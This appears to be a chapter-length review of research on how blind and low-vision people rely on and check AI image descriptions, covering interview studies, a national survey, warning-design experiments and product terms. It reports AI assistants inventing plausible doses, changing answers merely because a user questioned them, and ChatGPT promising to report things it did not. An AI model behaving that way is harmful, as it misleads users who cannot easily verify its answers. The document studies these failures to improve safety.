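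People did not check everything, and often had good reason not to. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* were accustomed to errors such as "dot corn" for "dot com" or "Heetos" for Cheetos, and corrected them without much thought. One called it "second nature." This works for words because a misread letter usually produces something that isn't a word. The habit doesn't help with doses, prices or dates, where a misread digit produces another plausible number.

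Some participants avoided tasks they couldn't check, such as looking for stains on clothing or finding something they had dropped. Xie and colleagues' participants, however, used Be My AI to find dropped earbuds and hair ties. They first worked out roughly where the object had landed, for example by listening, and pointed the camera there. The newer app gave usable positions, which participants could easily check by reaching for the object.

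For *I look at it as the king of knowledge* (2024), Adnin and Das interviewed 19 blind people who regularly used Be My AI. The interviews took place between January and March 2024. They identify four things that influenced whether someone checked an answer: what it was for, how much was at stake, how easy it was to check, and how believable it sounded. These factors can conflict. A person may check a believable answer because it concerns medicine, or accept a doubtful one because no sighted person is around.

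Believability is the most troublesome of the four. Participants often skipped checking unless something seemed "fishy," and several put the accuracy of chatbots at 90% or higher. Even the six who were more skeptical about AI in general tended to trust Be My AI's image descriptions. They said this was because the descriptions were detailed and because they valued not having to ask a sighted person. The earlier experiments showed that detail is weak evidence of accuracy, and valuing independence gives users a good reason to want a description to be right without making it more likely to be.

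### Where people draw the line

When asked in general terms, people say they are careful when the stakes are high. Adnin and Das's participants agreed that it was unsafe to rely entirely on AI for financial or medical decisions, including which medicine to take and whether food had expired. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, based on only six interviews so far, quotes one person who would double-check a medicine but didn't care whether a can of soda was Coke or Pepsi. Dey and colleagues heard much the same from their 19 participants. However, the two papers share researchers and a recruitment channel, so some people may have taken part in both.

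In logged use the line is less clear, since participants in the GPT-4o diary study asked about doses and allergens despite the researchers' warning.

A further weakness, as Dey and colleagues point out, is that users have to recognize in advance which questions are high-stakes. Confusing Coke with Pepsi makes no difference to most people's health, but confusing regular soda with diet can matter a great deal to someone with diabetes, and the cans feel the same. A casual request can also become more serious, as when a person asks what is on the kitchen counter and then takes a pill from the bottle the assistant mentioned.

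People's methods for checking important items vary in reliability. One of the six interviewees scanned the barcode first and then compared the result with the AI's description. This is a strong check of what a product is, because the barcode links to a stored record, but it does not give the expiration date, which varies between packages. Another interviewee took three or four pictures from different angles and believed the answer if it came up three times. This is a weaker check, because a model can repeat its mistake. For documents and money, a third interviewee called a human volunteer when the AI was "acting weird", which helps only when the user can tell that something is wrong.

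Four of Xie and colleagues' participants insisted that nothing could replace their orientation and mobility skills for travel. Be My AI had announced stairs in front of one of them but left out how far away they were, whether they went up or down, and whether there was a railing. She could have learned all of this with a cane or guide dog.

### Mistaken ideas of how the tools work

Adnin and Das also asked participants how they thought AI produced its answers. The replies were mostly about text chatbots rather than image recognition, but the same people used both. Most believed the tools looked up answers on the internet, including some users of ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search. Others thought the tools searched a huge database. One woman considered ChatGPT the "king of knowledge" and reasoned that if it had no answer, she wouldn't find one anywhere. Only four participants described something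 close to the real process, in which the model predicts one likely word after another. All four had programming experience or a partner in the technology industry.

These beliefs affect which errors a person expects. Someone who thinks an assistant looks things up may expect it to find nothing or an outdated page, but not to make up a plausible expiration date for a label it can't read. They may therefore take a specific answer as a sign that the assistant found something. Many assistants can now search the web, so the belief is closer to the truth than it was in early 2024, but a search can't recover a digit that the camera failed to capture.

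Another common belief was that correcting the AI in conversation would teach it, and several participants in both studies did so. The one who had received the wrong phone extension told Be My AI about the error, got an apology and felt that this helped to improve it. Another told the app that the "hiking pole" in a photograph might be a white cane, but the app kept calling it a hiking pole. Adnin and Das trace the belief partly to poor design. In early 2024, the buttons for rating ChatGPT's answers had no labels that a screen reader could read aloud, so many blind users didn't know the buttons existed and typed their feedback into the chat instead.

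Questioning an answer can still help if the user asks for evidence. The researchers gave participants a photograph of a man with a dog, which Be My AI described as a guide dog, possibly a Rottweiler. When one participant asked whether it was sure about the breed, it confidently said yes. He then demanded proof that the dog was a guide dog, and the app replied that it had assumed so because the man carried a white cane. The dog wore no harness. Asking for proof gave the participant a reason he could judge for himself, which asking whether the app was sure had not done. This is only one exchange, and a model can also make up its reasons.

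### Blaming the photograph

When Be My AI gave an inaccurate description, all 19 of Adnin and Das's participants first suspected a poor photograph or an unclear object. The app had also swapped the objects the man was holding in the sample picture, putting the cane in his left hand and the leash in his right. One woman wondered whether the upload had reversed the image, but it had not. Another participant applied the same reasoning to text: "If I get a bad response, I gave it a bad prompt."

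*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* calls this a self-blame bias and argues that it protects the model from scrutiny. One interviewee summed up the attitude as "garbage in, garbage out." Some participants in *Misfitting With AI* also doubted how well they had aimed the camera, though they sometimes sharply criticized the apps too.

Users who blame themselves for an error are often right that the photograph was the problem. In Garg and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 was about twelve times as likely to be wrong when a photograph had a defect. If half of a person's photographs had defects, roughly 12 of every 13 errors would involve a defective photograph.

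Blaming only the photograph is a mistake, because blur explains why a model can't read a label but not why it gives a dose anyway. The model could have abstained, and the user can't control whether it does. A person who blames only the photograph will sensibly take another one, but will trust the next fluent answer as much as the last and have little reason to complain to the company.

The apps can encourage self-blame. An app told one of Xie and colleagues' participants that her picture was blurry and that she should put the label in the frame, which she found very frustrating because she didn't know how. Eight of the 14 participants turned to human helpers for this sort of problem. One helper noticed that the lights were off and told the user to turn them on, whereas she expected an AI to report only that the room was dark.

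### The American Foundation for the Blind's survey

Interviews with one or two dozen people can't show how common any of this is. The American Foundation for the Blind's national survey is much larger. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,735 US adults who completed it between July 1 and October 15, 2025. The survey was open to people who used AI at least occasionally. Of the respondents, 1,070 had a disability or health condition and 665 did not; 368 were blind or had low vision.

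The foundation developed the questions with disability organizations and let people answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. The report does not list the recruitment channels. Respondents were unusually likely to be well educated and employed. About 72% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 84% had a job. They had all found a use for AI, so the results probably leave out many people who tried it and gave up.

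Among all users of AI visual descriptions, 7.5% rated them extremely accurate, 53.5% mostly accurate and 27.6% somewhat accurate. Disabled users gave higher ratings than nondisabled users, with 56.3% choosing "mostly accurate" compared with 46.4% of nondisabled users. The pattern was reversed for automatic captions of speech, which 50.5% of disabled users and 58.5% of nondisabled users rated "mostly accurate."

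Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people can detect errors in captions more easily than errors in visual descriptions. That fits the experiments, but the survey can't establish it, because disabled users may instead have more practice or may be comparing AI with having no description at all. The gap of about ten points is also uncertain by roughly nine points either way, based on the approximate number of users in each group. The report doesn't give separate accuracy ratings for blind and low-vision users. About 470 disabled respondents used visual descriptions, some 100 more than the total number of blind and low-vision people in the survey, so at least that many must have been sighted.

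People can rate the descriptions highly while knowing that the accuracy is hard for them to judge. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, one participant said blind people were probably the group "least able to tell" whether AI is hallucinating. Some participants stopped using the tools for this reason, while others decided the benefits outweighed the risk.

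The survey's clearest figures on reliance concern private material. Among blind and low-vision users of visual descriptions, 60% would prefer an AI tool to a human reader for sensitive information if the tool neither saved nor shared the images, but only 16% would if it shared them with a technology company. This suggests that many people who use AI to avoid showing a letter to a neighbor would change their minds if they thought the company kept a copy. Silverman and colleagues also note that blind participants asked sighted people to verify descriptions, but give no figure for how often.

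How people learned to use AI helps explain the mistaken ideas in the interviews. Of all respondents, disabled or not, 92% had taught themselves by playing with it, and only 9% had learned through a job or an online course. Many would have liked a course.

### Mistakes that hurt people or made life harder

The survey asked whether a mistake in a visual description had ever hurt the person or made their life harder. Ninety-one disabled users (about 19%) and 15 nondisabled users (about 9%) said it had. The percentages are calculated from the share of each group that used visual descriptions. Disabled people may rely on the descriptions more often and for more important things, which would give errors more chances to do harm. The question covered everything from annoyance to injury, so these percentages are not injury rates.

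In one published case, a person used AI to read the package for a tube of medicine that is applied to the skin. When they asked for the directions, the AI told them to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." They recognized the error and decided to confirm such information with a human from then on. In another case, a person used AI to read and complete tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. The AI gave information that would have caused serious filing mistakes if the person had not checked it with a human. It is not clear from the report of these cases whether either person was blind.

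Both errors were caught before they caused harm. A check the person had arranged in advance revealed the tax error, and the medicine error was obvious because nobody can chew an ointment. If the AI had wrongly told the person to apply the ointment four times a day instead of two, the answer would have sounded normal and the case would probably not be in the report.

A third respondent, who was blind or had low vision, may have lost a chance at a job because of inconsistent descriptions. An automated test for the job required decisions based on pictures. The respondent asked ChatGPT what the pictures showed, but its descriptions kept changing, and the respondent did not get the job. The changes showed that something was wrong, but the respondent had no way to find out during the test which description was right. Much of the blame lies with the employer's inaccessible test, since a sighted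 applicant would not have needed a description.

### Comments on appearance

People also rely on assistants to judge their own and others' appearance, where a mistake can embarrass or offend. Xie and colleagues' participants used Be My AI to match outfits, choose a tie and check makeup. One had it assess the color, placement and balance of hers. Others refused to use it this way. One found some AI output so strange that she wouldn't yet trust it with her fashion choices, and another was more confident asking a sighted person.

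A sighted person can check some of these answers, such as whether a shirt has a stain, but others, such as whether makeup looks balanced, are judgments on which people can reasonably disagree. A blind person who hears such a judgment can't look in a mirror and compare it with their own impression.

Be My AI made similar mistakes when describing other people. It missed a woman's ponytail and described her hair as cropped, and it called someone "an old woman" because of her gray hair. The participant who reported the second case suggested "a woman with grey hair" instead. One of Adnin and Das's participants noticed the app assuming that short hair meant a boy. A blind person who repeats such a guess in conversation may seem rude.

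Participants did not want the app to leave out personal details altogether. One enjoyed learning from a description that her friend was East Asian, which sighted people would have known from the start. Another liked hearing that her dogs looked happy but wanted to be able to change the description if she disagreed.

Users were also offended by replies that didn't involve a photograph. Three of Adnin and Das's participants asked chatbots about blindness and got the reply "I'm sorry, you're blind." ChatGPT told one of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees that blind people have stronger other senses or need someone to take care of them, and it did not acknowledge the mistake when corrected. These remarks cause no physical danger, but people use these tools partly to escape such attitudes.

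### Why few injuries appear in the record

None of the published accounts from these interviews and the survey describes a confirmed physical injury. The closest case in the studies covered so far is probably a respondent to Garg and colleagues' survey who may have been taking the wrong dose of a prescription drug before phoning the pharmacy. Silverman and colleagues quote only a few of the harm reports they received, so the others could include something worse.

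The lack of reported injuries is weak evidence that injuries are rare. The three main interview studies, by Alharbi, by Adnin and Das, and by Xie and their colleagues, included 59 people in all. If 1% of users were injured each year, there would be 10,000 injuries among a million users, but still a 55% chance that none of the 59 had been injured in a given year (0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 0.55). The interviewers also asked mainly about everyday use and checking, not accidents.

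Before an injury can enter any record, the person has to learn that the answer was wrong, connect the error with the harm and decide to tell somebody. Someone who takes the wrong strength of a drug and feels dizzy may blame the illness. A doctor or pharmacist who hears about it may record a dosing mistake without noting that an AI read the label. If half of the people injured learned of the error, a fifth of those reported it and half of the reports mentioned the AI, only five injuries in a hundred would be traceable to a visual assistant. These proportions are invented, but each step can only reduce the number of traceable injuries.

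Self-blame also makes reporting less likely, since people who think they took a bad photograph see nothing to report. Near misses are even more likely to go unreported, because someone who notices that an ointment can't be chewed, for example, has already solved the problem and moves on. Some participants in *Misfitting With AI* wanted a way to give feedback, but one described it as work that takes a lot of mental energy, involves getting out a keyboard and deserves payment.

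The evidence also disappears quickly. When Adnin and Das did their interviews, Be My AI lost the conversation about a picture once the user left it. Xie and colleagues asked their 14 participants for copies of descriptions, and only four supplied any. Most of the others had none or didn't want to share them because of the effort or the personal content.

Even a published case may lack the details needed to learn from it. The account of the chewable ointment doesn't name the app or the model or include the photograph, so readers can't tell whether the label was blurred, whether the model mixed in text from another package, or whether a newer version would make the same mistake.

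## Experiments on telling users how sure the system is

Someone who hears a plausible but wrong dose has no reason to doubt, check or report it unless the assistant gives them one. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues included stating confidence among the nine behaviors they proposed, but they did not test ways of doing it. Other researchers have tested some, mostly with descriptions of general pictures rather than medicine labels.

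A warning is useful only if it changes what the user does. When someone asks about a box of medicine, "I can't read the strength" helps them decide what to check, while "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to the drug's name, its strength and the color of the box. The warning also has to be short. At 200 words a minute, a 15-word disclaimer takes 4.5 seconds to hear, so a person who asks 20 questions a day would spend a minute and a half listening to it. It should also name a next step the user can carry out, such as turning the box or phoning the pharmacy, because otherwise it adds worry without improving the answer.

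### Captions that admit they may be wrong

*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* reports two studies of picture captions on Twitter, including an early experiment on wording. The captions came from 2016 Microsoft software, long before multimodal models.

In the first study, six blind people went through 14 tweets with captions. Six of the captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that some captions would be wrong and explained that phrases like "I'm not really sure but I think" reflected the software's confidence.

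Participants noticed these hedges and often believed the captions anyway. One tweet, from Hillary Clinton, was about proving wrong people who thought the country's best days were over. The photo showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but its caption began "I am not really confident" and described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman had said that she only half trusted the captions and had her daughter check pictures before she shared them, yet she said she would probably have retweeted this one as a photo of a skateboarder. She made sense of it by imagining that he was an older man.

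Another participant called the confidence statements the least useful information he heard, because people already know that a computer wrote the captions. He also expected smaller errors than the software made. When a caption mentioned a tennis racquet, he said he would understand if it turned out to be a badminton paddle, but the picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David. A hedge like "not really confident" suggests how likely an error is, but not how large it might be.

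For the second study, MacLeod and colleagues recruited 100 visually impaired Twitter users in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of four wordings:

| | Stresses being right | Stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "an 80% chance" | "a 20% chance I'm wrong" |
| Words | "I'm really confident" | "a small chance I could be wrong" |

Each participant rated ten captions, of which four fit the text of their tweet well, four fit badly and two were in between. The wording made no significant difference to trust in the captions overall, which averaged 3.9 out of 5. But when a caption fit badly, trust averaged 1.8 out of 3 if the wording stressed the chance of being wrong and 2.0 if it stressed the chance of being right, and ratings of how much the caption helped people understand the image were 3.4 and 3.8 out of 5. When a caption fit well, trust was the same either way, and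 people found the version that stressed the chance of being wrong slightly more helpful. MacLeod and colleagues therefore recommend stressing the chance of error. Numbers and words worked about equally well.

The effect on trust is small, and the statistical tests appear to treat each person's four ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Trust also hardly varied with the stated confidence, scoring 1.96 out of 3 for captions given a 25% or lower chance of being right and 2.0 for those given at least a 94% chance. The more cautious wording seems to have worked mainly by making people more willing to doubt captions that already sounded odd.

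Stressing the chance of error did not lower trust in captions that fit their tweets, so it is little help with errors that sound normal. Two of the four captions that fit contained such errors. In a tweet asking for wildlife photos, the software had mistaken two otters for a bear, and in a supermarket's tweet about summer entertaining, it had reported broccoli in a plate of pasta with pesto. If a visual assistant invented a dose when reading a medicine box, that error would fit its context just as well.

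The accuracy of the wording also depended on the confidence score behind it. The software gave a 98% chance that an image of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse on a green field. One of the versions meant to encourage doubt expressed that score as "There's no way I'm wrong about this."

### Comparing nine descriptions of one image

Chen and colleagues point out two problems with using this method today. Leading multimodal models often don't give outside developers a confidence score, and a single score would not suit a paragraph in which some statements are right and others wrong. Their prototype uses disagreement between descriptions instead. It works in five steps:

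1. The user supplies an image and a question.
2. The prototype sends them three times to each of three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. This produces nine descriptions.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits the descriptions into atomic facts, meaning single claims such as "the shirt is red."
4. It groups claims about the same thing, treats "red" and "crimson" as the same, and joins real differences with "or." The result is one combined description that shows how many times each model supported each version. For instance, a table top might be marble (three of three GPT answers and two of three from Gemini), glass (all three from Claude) or wood (one from Gemini).
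5. It condenses this into a summary of what the models agreed on, what they disagreed about and what only one of them mentioned.

A model's answers vary because it picks its words partly at random, and answers also vary between models because their developers trained them differently.

Chen and colleagues tested the prototype with 15 people who used screen readers and had used AI descriptions before. Nine were totally blind and six had some light perception. The nine test images were deliberately difficult. Three were of kinds that models handle poorly, such as maps and charts, three were poor photographs, and three raised questions of taste, such as whether a room's decor went together. Each participant got three images with a single description, three with a plain list of all nine descriptions, and three with the combined description and summary. They had up to four minutes per image to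 point out anything unreliable, whether a false claim, speculation or an opinion.

| What participants flagged (45 trials per condition) | One description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Sound claims, flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
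| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Average reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The total number of flags, including mistaken flags and irrelevant comments, rose 4.9-fold, from 24 to 118. Correct flags on false claims rose ninefold, from 7 to 63. Mistaken flags rose from 5 to 13, but fell from 22% to 13% of all flags on factual claims. The three poor photographs had the best results, with correct flags on false claims rising from 3 to 27 and mistaken flags only from 3 to 4.

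Nine descriptions contain many more false claims than one, so these numbers don't show that people became nine times as good at catching errors. Some of the errors they flagged in the combined version may never have appeared in the single description, and the study doesn't report how many errors participants could have flagged in each condition. The results show that disagreement makes people notice doubtful claims, but not how many wrong answers they would still believe.

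The fall in perceived reliability, from 5.78 to 3.93, has a similar limitation. Lower trust was appropriate for these images, which the researchers had chosen because they were difficult. But a well-calibrated signal should also leave trust high when the descriptions are right, and the study had no set of easy images to test that.

Participants relied on different clues when they had one description than when they had several. With one description, just over half of their flags were for a lack of detail, which suggests an incomplete answer more than a wrong one. One participant thought the description of a bar chart was very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps," although that image produced some of the most factual errors. With several descriptions, participants based about 95% of their flags on inconsistencies.

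Some claims were wrongly flagged as unreliable because one model mentioned them and another didn't. For example, only some descriptions of an ancestry map included Romania, so one participant flagged it, although the claim was correct. The prototype's summary separates disagreements from details that only one model mentioned, but listeners can still treat both as signs of error.

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred getting several versions to getting one, and 11 ranked the summary first. Only two ranked the full list first, and the other 13 complained that it was too much to process. Participants disagreed about how the system should tell them the level of support. Five preferred model names, four preferred percentages, four preferred no indication, and two preferred verbal labels such as "well-supported," which others found ambiguous. When participants could try their own images, they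 mostly chose serious ones, including health information and the path of a tornado.

The study didn't report how long people took with each version, so the extra listening time is unknown. It could be considerable, since even the combined description overwhelmed some participants. The prototype also needs at least 11 responses from AI models for each question, and the model that merges the descriptions can also make mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reading out variations would be difficult during live video. They suggest a higher pitch or a softer voice for doubtful claims, though one participant strongly preferred text because she had found Seeing AI's tones for light and dark hard to interpret.

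### Why agreement is not proof

One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about claims that all the models agreed on. That confidence is less justified if the models tend to make mistakes on the same images.

Suppose two models each misread the dose in 20% of photographs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of photographs (0.2 × 0.2). If they fail on the same photographs, both are wrong in 20%, and the second model does not help.

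A realistic case lies between these. Suppose a fifth of the photographs are blurred, and each model is wrong on 80% of the blurred ones and 5% of the others. Each model's overall error rate is still 20%, but both are now wrong on 13% of photographs (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05²). The table applies this to a drug that comes in only two strengths, so two wrong answers always match.

| When the models make errors | Both wrong | Both give the same answer | Shared answer is right |
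|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| Mostly on the same blurred photographs | 13% | 86% | 85% |
| On exactly the same photographs | 20% | 100% | 80% |

In the middle row, agreement raises the chance of a right answer only from 80% to 85%. On the blurred photographs alone, the models agree 68% of the time, and 94% of those shared answers are wrong. This could happen if both models tend to guess the more common strength and the user has the less common one. Agreement would then be most misleading on blurred photographs, where the user most needs a check.

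These figures are invented, and Chen and colleagues did not report how many false claims all their models shared. But in *Humanity's First Exam*, different models tended to fail on the same questions, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Three answers from the same model are probably even less independent. Nine descriptions that agree on a claim are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent descriptions would be, and a claim that appears in five of the nine doesn't have a 56% chance of being true.

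Disagreement between models is stronger evidence than agreement. If one model reads 100 mg and another reads 200 mg from the same label, at least one is wrong, even if they were trained similarly. An assistant can safely use disagreement to trigger a warning, but it shouldn't present agreement as confirmation. A check that fails for different reasons than the model does, such as a barcode scan, is more useful than a second model's reading. One interviewee in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* compared a barcode scan with the AI's description.

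### Checking a description by touch

Another approach is to let people explore the picture themselves. ImageExplorer, a phone app, lets blind people move a finger around an image and hear what is in each area, with audio cues to guide them. They can then open a second layer to hear about an object's parts. If a caption mentions a woman holding a phone and the user finds no phone near her hand, they have a specific reason to doubt the caption. In the study that Kim and colleagues cite, ImageExplorer made blind participants more skeptical of AI errors.

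The University of Michigan, which offers the system for licensing, promotes it as a means of "independent verification" of captions. That is too strong if software also supplies the labels for each area, because those labels can be wrong too. Exploring an image by touch can reveal a contradiction between two outputs, much as comparing descriptions can, but it can't confirm what was in front of the camera.

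Exploring an image by touch also takes effort. *ImageExplorer Deployment* (2024) reports that after the app's public release, 371 users uploaded 651 images over 12 months and explored them 694 times. That is an average of fewer than two images per person, so the app probably did not become a daily habit for most of them, though people may have had many reasons to stop. In *ImageAssist*, Nair, Zhu and Smith (2023) tried to make this kind of exploration easier. One of their tools lists the areas in an image, then guides the user's finger to the chosen one.

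TouchingSpace, an audio-haptic map that Liu, Dua and colleagues developed with a blind co-designer, gives users a more reliable way to check spoken claims. It turns a laptop's trackpad into a map of the area within 400 meters of a chosen place. Each point on the trackpad always stands for the same point on the map. A hum grows louder as the user's finger approaches a building, the trackpad vibrates when the finger enters it, and a voice says its name. The user can also hold down a key and ask an AI agent what the building is for or how far it is from somewhere else.

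A person who hears that a market lies to the east can therefore check by sliding a finger east. One of the 14 blind and low-vision participants did this, and eight checked at least one answer by finger. The check takes seconds, needs no second app or sighted helper, and applies to the particular claim in doubt. But when the agent told one participant that four places lay to the northwest, she swept over one of them without counting it and couldn't tell afterward whether she or the AI had made the mistake.

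Before the study, the researchers asked the agent 393 questions. The agent ran on a September 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its answers matched the map data 83% of the time. It scored at least 95% on questions about direction and distance from the finger, so its errors were mostly on other kinds of questions.

Users can't check by touch the agent's claims about what a place offers. The agent told one participant that a shop existed only online, although he had been inside it. Another had eaten at a restaurant and knew that the agent's answer about its vegan food was wrong. Both relied on memory to catch the error, which they couldn't do in an unfamiliar town, where people need the map most. Liu and colleagues note that the agent does not mark which of its answers the user can check by touch. The agent could fix this by adding a short "you can't check this on the map" to the answers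 that can't be checked.

The map and the agent also share the same geographic data. If the data put a pharmacy on the wrong corner, a user who checked the spoken answer by finger on the map would find the same error there. The study had no comparison group and planted no errors for people to find, so it shows that people use such checks, but not how many errors they catch.

The same idea could apply to objects. When two models in Chen and colleagues' study disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, one participant said he could settle it by holding the bottle. He would then distrust whichever model got the shape wrong, although the other could still be wrong about the dose.

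### Unreadable text, better photographs and human help

For printed text, the assistant could read the words exactly as printed and mark the gaps, for example "Take, unreadable, tablets twice a day." The listener would hear where the doubt is, and a short tone could replace the word "unreadable" to save time. None of the experiments described here tested this with blind users. It would also require separate software to find the illegible words, because a multimodal model told to transcribe a label can still fill a gap with a likely number. Reading everything on a package also takes time and can mix up the columns, as happened with the brownie recipe.

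Asking users for a better photograph has more support. In Hong and Kacorri's experiment, participants who heard "Don't know" nearly always changed something before trying again. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* recommends that systems tell users when the problem is the quality of the photograph rather than an error by the model. Because users already tend to blame themselves, the system should say "The photo is blurry" instead of guessing, and not wait until the user has challenged a guess.

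Users can also question an answer. One interviewee liked being able to ask, "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and hear that it was actually maroon. The researchers see this as a way to contest an answer, but the model may have changed its answer only because the user questioned it, as ChatGPT did over the scent of the spray bottle. A better test would be to take a new photograph and ask a question that doesn't hint at doubt or suggest an answer.

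If these steps don't resolve the doubt, the assistant can offer to connect the user to a person. Making this offer automatically when two readings of a dose disagree would catch some errors that sound too plausible for users to seek help on their own. The assistant should tell the user what is still unclear, so that the helper can check that first, and ask before sharing the photograph, since the user may have chosen AI to keep the label private.

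Human help has to come before any action that can't be undone. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* warns that getting it in time is harder when AI agents carry out tasks with many steps. An agent could misread a form in the second step and submit it in the tenth, and a volunteer called afterward couldn't undo the submission. The paper therefore recommends that agents ask for explicit confirmation before taking irreversible actions.

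### Do people stop listening to warnings?

If an assistant hedges every answer, people may learn to ignore the hedges, which could make all of these warnings pointless. The participants who joked about the Twitter captions seem to have learned to ignore the hedges within an hour. Hedging only some claims can also mislead. If an assistant adds "appears to be" to some claims, listeners may take the others as facts, as happened with the bar chart.

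Putting a warning on every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 carry a warning, an answer with a warning has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as with no warnings. If the assistant warns about only 15 answers, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones, an answer with a warning has a 53% chance of being wrong (8 out of 15), which makes it worth checking. An answer without one has about a 2% chance (2 out of 85).

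However, the two wrong answers without a warning become more dangerous because the user has good reason to trust them. Selective warnings still leave far fewer unnoticed errors if the user acts on them, but they require a model that can identify its doubtful answers. The selective prediction tests on VizWiz photographs suggest that identifying those answers is the hard part. If an assistant gives no warning for most of its errors, users will be falsely reassured when they don't get one.

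People may also dislike the designs that protect them best. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which crowdworkers on a visual task gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance on AI. Chen and colleagues' participants preferred the version that lowered their trust, but they were in a paid study that asked them to look for unreliable claims. They might feel differently about a list of disagreements when they only want to know which can is soup. Seven of the 15 wanted to switch between styles depending on the situation. Dey and colleagues worry that trust earned in casual use will carry over to serious tasks, which is one reason to keep warnings about doses and allergens on even for someone who prefers short answers elsewhere.

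Some signals are unobtrusive enough to give every time. Dey and colleagues point out that sighted users can see when a response has stalled or failed, while blind users may hear nothing. They recommend announcing that the system is still working or has failed. A brief sound would be enough to indicate that it is still working, and would not compete with warnings about accuracy.

### A medicine-label answer, rewritten

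The following example is an invented illustration, and nobody has tested either version with users. A person photographs a box of celecoxib, a painkiller that comes in several strengths, and asks what it is and how to take it. Glare hides the strength. A typical overconfident answer might be:

> This image shows a white and blue box of celecoxib capsules resting on a wooden kitchen counter. The strength is 100 mg, and the pharmacy label says to take one capsule twice a day with food. Please note that I may make mistakes, so always check important information.

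A better answer would be:

> I can't read the strength because of glare. The name is celecoxib, and the label says one capsule twice a day. Tilt the box away from the light and take another photo. If the strength is still unreadable, ask your pharmacist before taking any.

The second version has 44 words instead of 48 because it leaves out the counter, the colors and the general disclaimer. The user hears about the missing strength in the first 2.4 seconds, before they might stop listening. The assistant gives the name and directions but not the strength because only its confidence in the first two meets the threshold for answering. The pharmacist is a better choice than a second chatbot because the pharmacy has a record of what it dispensed.

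Separate image-quality software should detect the glare, because a model's own explanation of why it can't read something may also be made up. If the user asks for a guess anyway, the assistant could reply, "Possibly 100 mg, but I can't see the number, so don't use this to choose a dose." If the next photograph is clear, the assistant can just say, "Celecoxib, 200 mg."

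## What products warn, what backup they offer, and who is responsible

Under Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026), users agree not to rely on Be My AI to read a prescription dose or check whether food contains something they are allergic to. They also agree not to use it in an emergency, in place of a white cane or guide dog, or as the only basis for an action that could hurt someone. A separate safety list prohibits using the app to cross the street, whether the help comes from a volunteer or the AI. The company added the express AI restrictions in this version of the terms, which took effect on February 12, 2026 for new users and on March 1 for everyone else.

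The list is specific, and it covers tasks on which the evidence is bad, such as reading doses.

### What companies advertise and what they rule out

In Apple's App Store, Be My Eyes promotes its app for reading product labels, expiration dates and cooking instructions, and for sorting paper mail. The description contains no safety warning. It covers both the volunteers and the AI, so it does not strictly contradict the terms, but new users can't tell from it which tasks the company wants people, rather than the AI, to handle.

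The rule is hard to follow with food labels. Reading the label on a jar of sauce is an advertised use, but checking the same label for peanuts with Be My AI breaks the terms, even though the photograph and the model's chance of misreading it may be identical. Mail poses a similar problem. Be My Eyes asks people, on its help page *Using Be My AI*, not to process sensitive personal or financial information with the AI, but a user can't apply that rule to a letter without knowing what the letter is.

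Microsoft's *Seeing AI User Manual* (2024) gives broader warnings. It says that the app is not always accurate and that people should not use it where they could be "harmed or injured," or as their main or only way of learning about their surroundings. Microsoft makes users responsible for judging whether the app could cause unreasonable harm in their circumstances. To judge that, a blind person would need to know how often the app misreads a given kind of label, but the manual contains no error rates.

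Microsoft also reports that a clinical evaluation found the app "safe and effective for use as intended by the manufacturer." This assurance is weaker than it sounds, because the company tells people not to use the app wherever they could get hurt. Microsoft's product page, *Seeing AI*, promotes the app as "designed to help you navigate your day." "Navigate" is probably figurative, but a blind traveler could reasonably take it literally.

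There is some evidence that such warnings don't stop people. Participants in the GPT-4o diary study asked about doses and allergens despite the researchers' warning, and 45% of Garg and colleagues' respondents would rely wholly or mostly on AI for medication labels. Both studies predate the new Be My Eyes terms, but few users are likely to have heard those terms in full, since they are roughly 7,000 words long and take more than half an hour to hear at 200 words a minute. The safety list is near the beginning, though, and asterisks mark the bold passages so that screen reader users can find them.

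A reminder at the moment of use would probably reach more people. If a photograph showed a pharmacy label, the app could repeat the rule in one sentence and offer a better source. Refusing to read the label would enforce the rule more strictly, but the user would get neither the drug's name nor the dose, even when both were in focus.

### A warning that screen reader users could not hear

Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI displayed a warning when a user opened ChatGPT's video mode on a phone. It warned against using the mode for live navigation or for decisions that "may impact your health or safety." The message disappeared quickly, and screen reader users, including many blind people, could not access it.

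Participants who relied on hearing missed the warning but heard ChatGPT's promises to report things as they came into view, which it did not keep. The design also made the warning least likely to reach the people who needed it most, since a sighted user could see an obstacle anyway.

A simple fix would be for the app to read the warning aloud, which would take about four seconds, and keep the text in a menu for anyone who missed it. OpenAI may have changed the warning since the study. A user can check by turning on a screen reader and starting a video session.

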